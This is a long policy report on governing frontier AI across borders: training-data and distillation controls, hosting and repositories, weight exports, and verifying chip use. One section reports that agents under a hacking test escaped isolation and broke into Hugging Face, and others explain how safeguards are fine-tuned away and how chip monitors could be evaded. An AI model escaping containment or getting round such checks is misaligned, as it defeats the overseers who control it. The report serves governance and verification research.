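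The proposal also does not restrict existing data, including the public sequences that Maiwald and colleagues used. It assumes that the most dangerous abilities require measurements of what viruses do, which are expensive and often do not exist yet. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict how well a virus will thrive from sequences alone. If larger models can predict transmissibility this way, restricting new measurements will achieve much less. Even so, suppliers have the best chance of leverage with new measurements, because they can set the conditions before anyone has a copy.

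### Training on a rival's outputs

A developer can also use the answers of another model as training data, which is called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own models, but American developers forbid competitors to distill them without permission. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but resellers get around this with networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

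In February 2026 Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) describes a second report, from September, that covered at least seven Chinese developers. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, 23 million in the same months to Moonshot, and 12.1 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek. Alibaba's operators allegedly added a fixed instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning, then trained Alibaba's Qwen models on the results.

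At the peak, over 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or about 850 each. A busy software company could easily generate that much traffic from one account, so a provider has to look for patterns across accounts. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that the shared instruction allowed Anthropic to link the accounts.

The US government supports the accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. Some of its details are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but both came out months after R1, so they could at most have helped with later versions. China rejects the allegations,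 according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Moonshot has said its Kimi K3 model improved because of a new architecture, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

Suppliers can make this data harder to get. Anthropic says that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Anthropic's most advanced model, Fable, but found the defences too strong and turned to an older model. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that measures against distillation would affect some Chinese developers sooner than limits on rented compute would. Measures against distillation make it harder to refine existing models, while a shortage of compute hinders the large training runs needed to build new ones.

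A complete cut-off looks unlikely, though. Chinese developers also buy logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). A provider cannot detect these purchases from its own traffic.

The agencies advise American developers to verify who their customers are, share information about suspicious accounts, and secretly give suspected distillers altered answers or a weaker model (Help Net Security, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, 2026). Existing export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation (Osmonbekov, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions and blacklisting. It is unclear how serious that threat is, since by June the administration had already held off blacklisting DeepSeek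 and more than 100 other Chinese firms to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, 2026).

Anthropic makes a safety argument as well as a commercial one. It says distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that publishing their weights would spread dangerous abilities further. This is plausible, because the distillers mostly wanted reasoning and coding skills and had little reason to copy refusals. But the agencies are mainly concerned with America's technological lead, and would presumably object even to a distilled model with excellent safeguards.

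A shared safety limit could let companies sell their models' outputs for training if the buyer agreed to have the new model tested. It would also need to deal with a gap in compute thresholds, because a distilled model can gain abilities from a much larger training run that does not count toward its own total.

### Laws that already cover data

Brackett criticises US policymakers for moving from one kind of data to the next without a plan for all of them. The main laws in Europe, the United States and China have different purposes, and none was written mainly to prevent dangerous AI capabilities.

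The EU's AI Act comes closest to serving safety. Since August 2025 it has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027. In the official template, developers list the main datasets and the most heavily scraped websites. They also state whether other AI models generated any of the data and name those models, so a developer that sells in Europe would have to disclose distillation or lie about it. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders. Developers must describe how they removed illegal content, but hazardous virology is mostly legal to publish, so they need not say whether they filtered it out.

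The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, in force since April 2025, restricts deals that would give China, Russia and other countries of concern access to Americans' data. For human genomes, it applies to data on more than 100 people. The rule aims to prevent espionage, blackmail and military use, and it expressly excludes pathogen data found within human genetic datasets. A safety rule for pathogen data could use the same method, which is to define categories of data, set a threshold for each and require sellers to identify buyers, but apply it to buyers in every country.

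China restricts data exports to protect privacy and national security. Most companies need a government security assessment before they export "important data". They also need one if, in a single year, they export the personal data of more than a million people or the sensitive personal data of more than 10,000. These rules could keep some hazardous datasets in China, but they do not stop Chinese developers from training on them. They could also make a shared safety limit harder to enforce. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in the country to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval, so a foreign regulator would probably need the Chinese government's consent to examine a Chinese developer's training data.

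## Hosting and distribution of trained models

A regulator who cannot examine a developer's training data may still be able to test the finished model and restrict its use. How long that remains possible depends on how the model reaches its users.

### Three routes to the user

Most people use a model through its developer's own service, such as ChatGPT or Claude, or through an app that sends requests to that service. Many businesses instead use a cloud marketplace, where a company such as Microsoft or Google runs models from several developers and sells access to them.

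The third route is a repository, a website from which anyone can download weights. Hugging Face, an American company with French founders, runs the largest one, and Alibaba runs its main Chinese counterpart, ModelScope. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026).

| Route | What the host can do | When its power ends |
|---|---|---|
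| Developer's own service | Test before launch, verify users, log and refuse requests, suspend accounts, withdraw the model | When someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them |
| Cloud marketplace | Ask for test results before listing a model, log its use, suspend customers, remove it | When the customer moves to another host or runs the weights itself |
| Repository | Ask for test results before an upload, make users identify themselves, remove files | When the download finishes |

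A state can quickly shut off a hosted model, as the US government showed in June 2026. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* describes a letter of 12 June in which the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences before any foreign person could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released only days earlier. A second letter exempted some trusted partners, and Fable returned on 1 July with more safeguards, but only approved American institutions could use Mythos.

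The same power could enforce a shared safety limit, for instance by suspending a model that had failed a test. But the Commerce Department never published its letters, and it based the restriction on users' nationality. At a G7 lunch that month, President Macron of France warned that an American off switch would hurt both the economies that relied on American AI and the companies selling it. Foreign customers who fear losing access have a reason to prefer models they can download.

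### What one server can run

A published model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, would take up about 1,000 gigabytes if each were stored in 8 bits (one byte). An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes. That is enough to hold the whole model, with about 128 gigabytes left for the text being processed.

The American remote-access rule applies only above about 750 such chips. A customer could rent 94 of these servers, each running its own copy of the model, and stay below the limit. One server draws around 10 kilowatts before cooling, about as much as a home charger for an electric car, so nobody would find one by looking at power use.

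Larger models need only a little more hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). At 8 bits per parameter, it would need three H200 servers. Compressing a model to 4 bits usually loses some accuracy, but K3 would then fit on one server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. Much smaller models run on ordinary laptops.

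After a model is released, chip and cloud rules can still limit how many copies someone runs at once. Serving millions of people, or mounting an attack with thousands of AI agents, would require a cluster that a provider could notice. A long training run to build a more capable model from the released one would too. But a small group that wants a model's help with a pathogen may need only one copy, and chip and cloud rules can do little to prevent that. A threshold low enough to cover the group's server, such as eight chips, would also cover those of many universities, hospitals and small companies.

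Safeguards built into a model offer little protection once people can download it. Gomes cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove these safeguards within minutes. A limit on dangerous capabilities therefore has to apply before the developer publishes the weights.

### What the repositories refuse

Hugging Face's content policy bans illegal material, malware, sexual content involving children and sexual images made without the subject's consent, among other things. The company relies heavily on users to report violations. It can then restrict access to the files, disable them or ask the uploader to make changes. Uploaders can also gate a model, requiring users to give their details and accept a licence before downloading it, as Meta does with its Llama models. Nobody has to show that a model has passed a test for dangerous capabilities.

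The policy has had limited effect on models that people wanted to keep. In 2022 a YouTuber uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a notoriously racist message board. Hugging Face first restricted access and then disabled downloads, but people had already downloaded the model more than a thousand times, and copies remained available elsewhere. Gating failed similarly in 2023. Meta gave the first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network about a week later.

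Users can also move banned models to other repositories. In 2025 the image-model site Civitai banned models that imitate real people. The news site 404 Media then found that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, and that many had been used to make sexual images.

ModelScope has to follow Chinese law on online content, which is much stricter about politics than the law that applies to Hugging Face. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023. Chinese developers commonly publish models on both sites, so a safety rule that bound only one would leave the same files available on the other.

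Neither company could test every upload, but both can check a model's size and could ask for an approved evaluator's certificate above, say, 500 billion parameters. Size is a rough substitute for a compute threshold, because training compute also depends on the amount of training data, which can't be determined from the files. Testing every modified version would also be impractical. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission. The evaluator could instead test the original model once with its safeguards removed, since someone will probably remove them anyway.

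### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and tried to isolate them from the internet. The agents escaped, found exposed Hugging Face credentials online and used them together with weaknesses in the company's systems to break in. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

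Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no sign that the intruders had tampered with public models. But an intruder who replaced the weights of a popular model could reach thousands of companies through a site they trust. Users can detect the swap by comparing the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, with one the developer has published elsewhere. A repository that enforced a safety limit would be an even more attractive target, because it would also store test results and the identities of people who had downloaded restricted models. Security rules for developers' data centres would need to cover repositories too.

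The breach also shows why incident reports need to reach a common authority. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and announced it publicly on 21 July. An authority that could question every major developer might have connected the two companies' findings sooner, although OpenAI could not have reported the activity before noticing it. Brando Benifei of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026).

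### What European law requires

In the European Union, the developer of a general-purpose model is responsible for it however people access it. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Since 2 August 2025, developers of new models have had to document them, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses systemic risk, the developer must also test it for misuse, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack.

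A developer that releases an open-weight model under a free and open-source licence can skip some of the documentation. It must still meet the copyright and training-summary duties, and models with systemic risk get no exemption, according to the news site Arab 48 (2026).

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published training summaries. Chinese companies were among the recipients.

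Open-weight developers were not the least compliant with the mandate for training data transparency. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026) reviewed five published training data summaries and passed four, including Hugging Face's. It found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. For a hosted model, this would cut off European users. For a model with open weights, the Commission could order the developer to stop offering it in Europe and could press repositories and cloud providers to remove it, but could not retrieve copies already downloaded. A fine would also have little effect on a foreign developer with no European staff or revenue.

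The EU's rules also leave a gap for changes made after release. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the original training compute, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model trained with 10²⁵. Removing the safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so whoever removes them does not take on the provider's duties. A repository that only stores the model is not its provider either. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to handle reports of illegal content, but weights with dangerous capabilities are not necessarily illegal.

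Open weights do make models easier for regulators to evaluate. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre is evaluating Chinese models on its own servers and did not need to negotiate special access with their developers, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026). It can check the developers' safety claims for as long as it likes, but only after the models have been released to the public.

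### American and Chinese controls on exporting weights

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule and published that January, would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including some made abroad, and companies were to comply from 15 May 2025. The bureau announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it, including the weight controls, in November 2026.

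The control never applied to published weights, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* points out. Its threshold would have risen with the best open-weight model, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, so if someone published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models below that level would no longer need a licence. This makes sense if the purpose is to keep rivals from getting models they cannot already download. As a safety limit it would have been perverse, because a developer would have needed permission to send its weights to one foreign data centre but not to publish them worldwide.

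China, by contrast, may restrict exports of some AI models. On 16 October 2026 its government proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of controlled exports, 23 of them related to AI. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the criteria for models include 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Kimi K3 would meet the parameter criterion. The controls would not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The public consultation ran until 15 November, but exporters of the listed technologies have had to register since the day of the announcement.

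It is unclear whether putting weights on a public website would count as an export. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets the registration rules as partly an attempt by Beijing to define an AI export. It also notes that China has mostly used the list for technologies that give it leverage over other countries, such as rare-earth processing. The purpose is therefore probably closer to that of American chip controls than to safety. Still, an office that licensed the release of weights could ask for a safety test before approving it, and the United States has no such office.

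### American efforts to restrict Chinese models

American companies use Chinese open-weight models heavily. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. In August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, accounted for 60% of the tokens requested by OpenRouter's American users. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. The true share could be higher, because OpenRouter's data excludes companies that run the weights themselves.

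Since 2025, US officials have considered several ways to reduce this use. The Decoder lists sanctions on Chinese developers, official security warnings, and an executive order that would impose security duties and liability on American companies that host Chinese models. The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the effort. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred to ban specific models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration then left open models out of its voluntary AI framework. On 20 November, two House committee chairmen proposed banning Chinese models from federal systems and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

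Making hosts liable would have the most effect on distribution, because it would reach cloud marketplaces and Hugging Face, but it would do little about copies on private servers. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. The coding company Anysphere, for example, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Nvidia, Microsoft and other large companies also defended open weights in a July letter. OpenAI signed later, although the Times reports that it was privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese models. Many of these companies have money at stake, either because they sell access to open models or because open models undercut their own.

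Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* comes closest to a shared safety limit. It proposes testing all models, including American ones, for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and making access to the US market depend on the results. Chinese developers could comply with such a rule, which they could not do with a ban based on country of origin. However, market access gives Washington less leverage over developers that give their weights away than over those that sell a service.

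### The dispute over open weights

Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models could make AI less safe, because people who lose legal access will turn to unofficial copies, foreign providers and private hardware, where nobody can monitor them. Gomes also expects countries with few AI chips to become more dependent on American and Chinese clouds, and thinks a ban will probably fail, as American limits on exporting encryption did in the 1990s. Gomes would rather leave the weights open and put safeguards into the chips that run them.

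The evidence that restrictions lead people to hide what they do is indirect. Gomes points to chip smuggling and to a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Neither involved a restriction on publishing weights, and no major state has tried one. Smugglers also need someone to sell them chips, but if a developer never publishes a model, there are no unofficial copies to find unless someone steals the weights. Gomes accepts that limits can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and claims only that displacement may cancel out the gain.

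Gomes also notes that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards of closed models as well as open ones. Researchers did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, using the company's own fine-tuning service, for less than $0.20. But OpenAI could inspect such examples, suspend the account and fix the service, which the developer of a published model cannot do.

The main reply to Gomes is that public weights can't be recalled, which matters for honest mistakes as well as misuse. If evaluators discover a dangerous capability in a hosted model six months after launch, the developer can block it that day, but if the weights are public, everyone who downloaded them keeps the capability. A developer that waits too long can still publish the weights later, so it makes sense to demand more evidence before a release than before a delay.

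Waiting also has drawbacks, as the Hugging Face breach showed. When the company tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. It instead ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Special access for approved defenders would solve the problem of blocked requests, but defenders would still have to send stolen credentials and attack data to another company. Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

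How much a restriction on publishing model weights achieves depends largely on who else joins it. US government evaluators judged GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier, and put another Chinese model about eight months behind the frontier. If only American developers stopped publishing weights, people could still download similarly capable Chinese models about six to eight months later. That might be enough time to fix software that a new model could attack, but not to prepare for a new kind of biological threat. A limit that also bound Chinese developers could remain effective for longer. It could also exempt smaller models, which would preserve most of what Gomes wants for countries with few chips.

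### Whose agreement would matter

China's agreement would matter most for open weights, because its companies publish the most capable open models. Alibaba develops Qwen and owns ModelScope, a model-hosting platform. National Law Review reports that about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face are based on Qwen. A rule covering Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai would reach most of the leading Chinese open models. Beijing could bind all four companies under domestic law, and its draft export controls would give it a way to do so.

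The United States has jurisdiction over Hugging Face, the largest cloud marketplaces and most developers of closed frontier models. It could require American hosts to ask for test results before listing any model above a certain size, including Chinese models. This would be a large change, because the US government left open models out of its own framework.

France is home to Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of open-weight models, and Hugging Face has a large office in Paris. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Mistral has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, while Meta has not. France would probably resist a limit that left Europe dependent on American services, since Macron has complained about the off switch. Strict rules for Mistral alone could also drive away its customers.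 In October 2026, a leading German technology company said it was dropping Mistral for Chinese open models.

Hugging Face and ModelScope could make an untested model harder to find by refusing to host it, and most businesses would avoid a model that no reputable site carried. But a determined developer could still publish it through a file-sharing network, as whoever leaked LLaMA did. An agreement between the repositories would therefore help enforce a limit that the main developers had accepted, but it could not replace that limit.

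## How compliance could be checked across borders

China would probably accept a limit on its developers only if it could tell whether American developers were following the same limit, and the United States would want the same assurance about China. Each would need to know where the AI chips are, what they are being used for, and whether anyone is hiding more.

Three surveys cover most of the methods researchers have proposed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume the violator is a government prepared to spend billions of dollars. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, needing research, or speculative. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask how small a cluster of chips can be before each method fails.

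### Where the chips are

The simplest method is a register. Owners would report how many AI chips they have and where, and update the entry whenever they moved or sold any. Inspectors would visit and check a random sample. If a data centre had declared 10,000 chips and secretly moved 200 of them, an inspector who looked for 200 chips chosen at random would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one missing. Cameras and perimeter controls could detect chips being removed between visits.

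Scher and Thiergart think states could set up a register of AI chips in less than a year and start inspections immediately. The first count would be the hardest, because millions of AI chips already exist and nobody has tracked them centrally. New chips would be easier to track, since fewer than 20 factories make them and inspectors could compare the register with memory makers' deliveries. Taiwan and South Korea would have to open their suppliers' records, and every state that hosts the chips would have to admit inspectors.

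Inspectors can also check a chip's location remotely by timing a signal. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so if a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel from a server to a chip and back, the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. For example, a server in Singapore could check a chip that should be in Malaysia. If the chip were in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, the round trip would take at least 38 milliseconds. A fast answer is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, since its owner can delay a signal but can't make it travel faster than light, while a slow answer proves little because cable detours and network equipment also add delays. Each server's measurement places the chip within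 a circle around that server, so with several servers, the chip must be in the area where the circles overlap.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, concluded that timing signals to and from a chip was the most promising way to locate it. GPS is easier to fake, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. Ansari cites an estimate that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years, using several dozen servers. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), researchers at Georgetown University put the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is enough to show that a chip has left Malaysia for Shanghai, but not to tell two neighbouring data centres apart.

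Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that owners can easily route such signals through other computers, but this only slows the answer. The more serious danger is that someone with physical access extracts the chip's key and uses it to make a computer in Malaysia answer for a chip in Shanghai. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand an attack by a government laboratory, and they expected better-protected chips to take at least two years. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by features of their hardware instead of keys. Their method correctly identified up to 100% of chips, though only in small tests.

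Ansari rates software checks of a chip's location as near-term but says strongly tamper-resistant checks still need research. Current methods may therefore be good enough to catch smugglers but not to verify a treaty between rival states. Even a perfect location check would not show who was renting the chip.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

In 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool for tracking chips. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. A small program on each server sends data about the chips to Nvidia's cloud service, and customers can use the results to show US export officials where their chips are.

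Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide. According to Nvidia's documentation, the tool can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only on the company's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which excludes the older H100 and H200. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not given a start date, listed the chips covered or explained what happens to operators that refuse.

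Some companies will cooperate if it helps them get chips. An executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would gladly adopt the tool if that helped get its orders approved. Under a shared safety limit, governments could likewise offer faster licences to operators that accept checks. However, Nvidia's requirement leaves out American operators, which own most of the world's compute.

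The US Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory through the Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025. The Senate bill would require location checks on exported chips within 180 days, according to a summary in PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a softer version by 42 votes to 0. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version required neither tracking technology nor remote shut-off, and that the commerce secretary could waive some of the rules.

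By November the Senate had put the act into its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Like the MATCH Act, it is due to stay in the final bill, which Congress has not yet passed. Eastland reports that the act would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Inventory monitoring might amount to serial numbers and regular counts, which are easier to falsify than a timed signal.

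The Senate bill also requires a study of tamper prevention and of ways to verify what chips are doing. The Commerce Department could then require these features within two years of the study. A law against smuggling could therefore produce the hardware needed to check compliance with a safety limit. But the requirement would apply only to exported chips, and China would be unlikely to accept an agreement that left out chips inside the United States.

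Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told a congressional commission that location checks were probably worth the burden even if smugglers could sometimes get around them. Lohn added in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which would have to follow up suspicious results, was underfunded.

### What the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to rule out a forbidden training run. An operator could declare every large job its chips had done. Inspectors would confirm as many of these jobs as they could, then work out whether the unexplained time was long enough for a forbidden run.

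For example, 20,000 H100s provide 14.4 million chip-hours in 30 days, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to confirm how slightly more than half of the chip-hours were used. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to confirm 95%. They would also need to add up the unexplained chip-hours across sites.

Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer would save copies of the model's weights at regular intervals, and software on the chips would record a cryptographic hash of each copy so that nobody could alter it unnoticed. An inspector would pick a few intervals at random, start from one saved copy, run the declared code on the declared data, and check whether the result matched the next copy. Ansari rates this method as needing research, because nobody has a version that is both provably secure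 and practical for frontier training. The repeated work would also have to happen in a data centre that both governments trusted with the developer's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

A less intrusive method is to infer what a computing job is doing from its power use and network traffic, as cloud providers can. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy, and says the method could be used now where the operator cooperates. Nobody had systematically tested it on operators who were trying to disguise their work. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult to use against a government, though inspectors might do better if they could briefly see the code and learn what undisguised jobs look like.

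Inspectors could also limit how fast groups of chips exchange data. Chips that train a model together have to exchange corrections to its weights. For a model with a trillion parameters, each full set of corrections takes up about 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, while an answer to a user takes up a few kilobytes. A group of 128 chips could therefore have fast internal connections but only a slow one to the outside, which would let it answer users but make it hard to join a larger training run. A network tap, a device on the outside cable, would measure the traffic.

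Scher and Thiergart find these limits especially promising because inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code. Ansari is more doubtful, rating limits built into chips as speculative but external ones as near-term. Newer training methods exchange data much less often. The developers of the model INTELLECT-1 synchronised their computers only every 38 minutes. Researchers have discussed a cap of 1 gigabyte per second, but at that speed a group could send the full 2,000 gigabytes in 33 minutes. If such methods work for frontier models, which remains unclear, the cap would need to be much lower.

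A more ambitious design puts a second, secure processor beside the AI chip, inside a sealed case. This module would monitor the data going in and out, count operations, and control which other chips the AI chip could connect to. If someone opened the case, the module would erase its keys or disable the chip. It could also require a digital licence that an international regulator renewed for as long as the owner complied. RAND, a research organisation, has described one scheme in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expires.

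In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026 Ansari found that nobody had built either of the leading designs or tested one against physical attack. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, plus 4 years before chips with the new features are widespread. Scher and Thiergart's estimate looks optimistic, although it assumed strong political support that the work has not had.

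If limits are based on capabilities, a developer could have one model tested and then use another. Confidential computing could confirm that the tested model and the one in use have the same weights and code, without revealing them. Ansari notes that the H100's version of this technology did not cover jobs that ran across several chips, which is how frontier models run.

### Whether anyone is hiding chips

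Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would need to search only for older ones. They report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable, but they estimate that roughly a million chips would remain unaccounted for. Finding the buildings that house the chips is harder. Epoch AI has identified sites holding only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for the largest sites.

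Koopmanschap and Barten compare how sites of different sizes look from outside. The last column is calculated assuming that the chips run at 40% of their peak speed.

| H100-equivalents at one site | What outsiders could notice | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Around 100 megawatts of power use; hard to conceal | 3 days |
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts; large cooling towers or chillers | 1 month |
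| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt; chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 10 months |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 years |

Satellite images can help identify data centres of about 10 megawatts or more, mainly by their cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site fits into about 2,000 square metres, and few other buildings that small have cooling towers. In a small sample, an image classifier made by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all those below. A state can take satellite pictures without anyone's permission. Aircraft and drones give a closer view but need access to the other country's airspace.

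Electricity records help in much the same range. The world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to look at each one. But a site with 100 chips draws about as much power as an ordinary mid-sized business, and there are millions of those. Cryptocurrency mines also cause false alarms because they use a lot of power around the clock. Infrared cameras can detect the heat from a large site, but they too can't easily distinguish AI from other computing. The hosting state would have to make its utilities share their records, and a site with its own generators might not appear in them at all.

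Trade statistics can reveal missing shipments, as the gap between Malaysian and Chinese records did. Ansari rates this kind of analysis as deployable now. The analysis needs honest figures from at least one of the two customs authorities, and it shows that goods have gone missing but not where they are.

People who work at a hidden site may be the best source of information about it, though smaller sites employ fewer people who might talk. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, partly because they can reveal almost any kind of violation. In May 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. Informants could receive 10 to 30% of the fines collected, and *Chips smuggling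 bill clears US Senate* adds that employers could not dismiss them for reporting. The bill then went to the House. A shared safety limit would need to protect people who report their own government's projects, which is much harder to guarantee. An engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret military cluster could face prosecution for espionage in either the United States or China.

These methods are much weaker when a government tries to hide something, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot then rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and Thiergart are even less hopeful about finding secret data centres, except perhaps those with more than 50,000 chips, and would focus on tracking chips from the factory. That seems the better plan, because only a few suppliers would have to cooperate. Its weakest point would be chips made before an agreement.

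### What works now

The table gives Ansari's ratings where they exist, with the other surveys' views where they add something.

| Check | Readiness | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Near-term; Scher and Thiergart say under a year | Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and hosting states |
| Inspections | Deployable now | Every hosting state |
| Location by signal delay | Near-term in software | Chip designers, mostly American; China for Huawei's chips |
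| Judging work from power and traffic | Deployable now with willing operators | Data-centre operators and their hosting states |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Needs research | Developers, and a host that both sides trust |
| Limits on outside networks | Near-term | Operators and hosting states |
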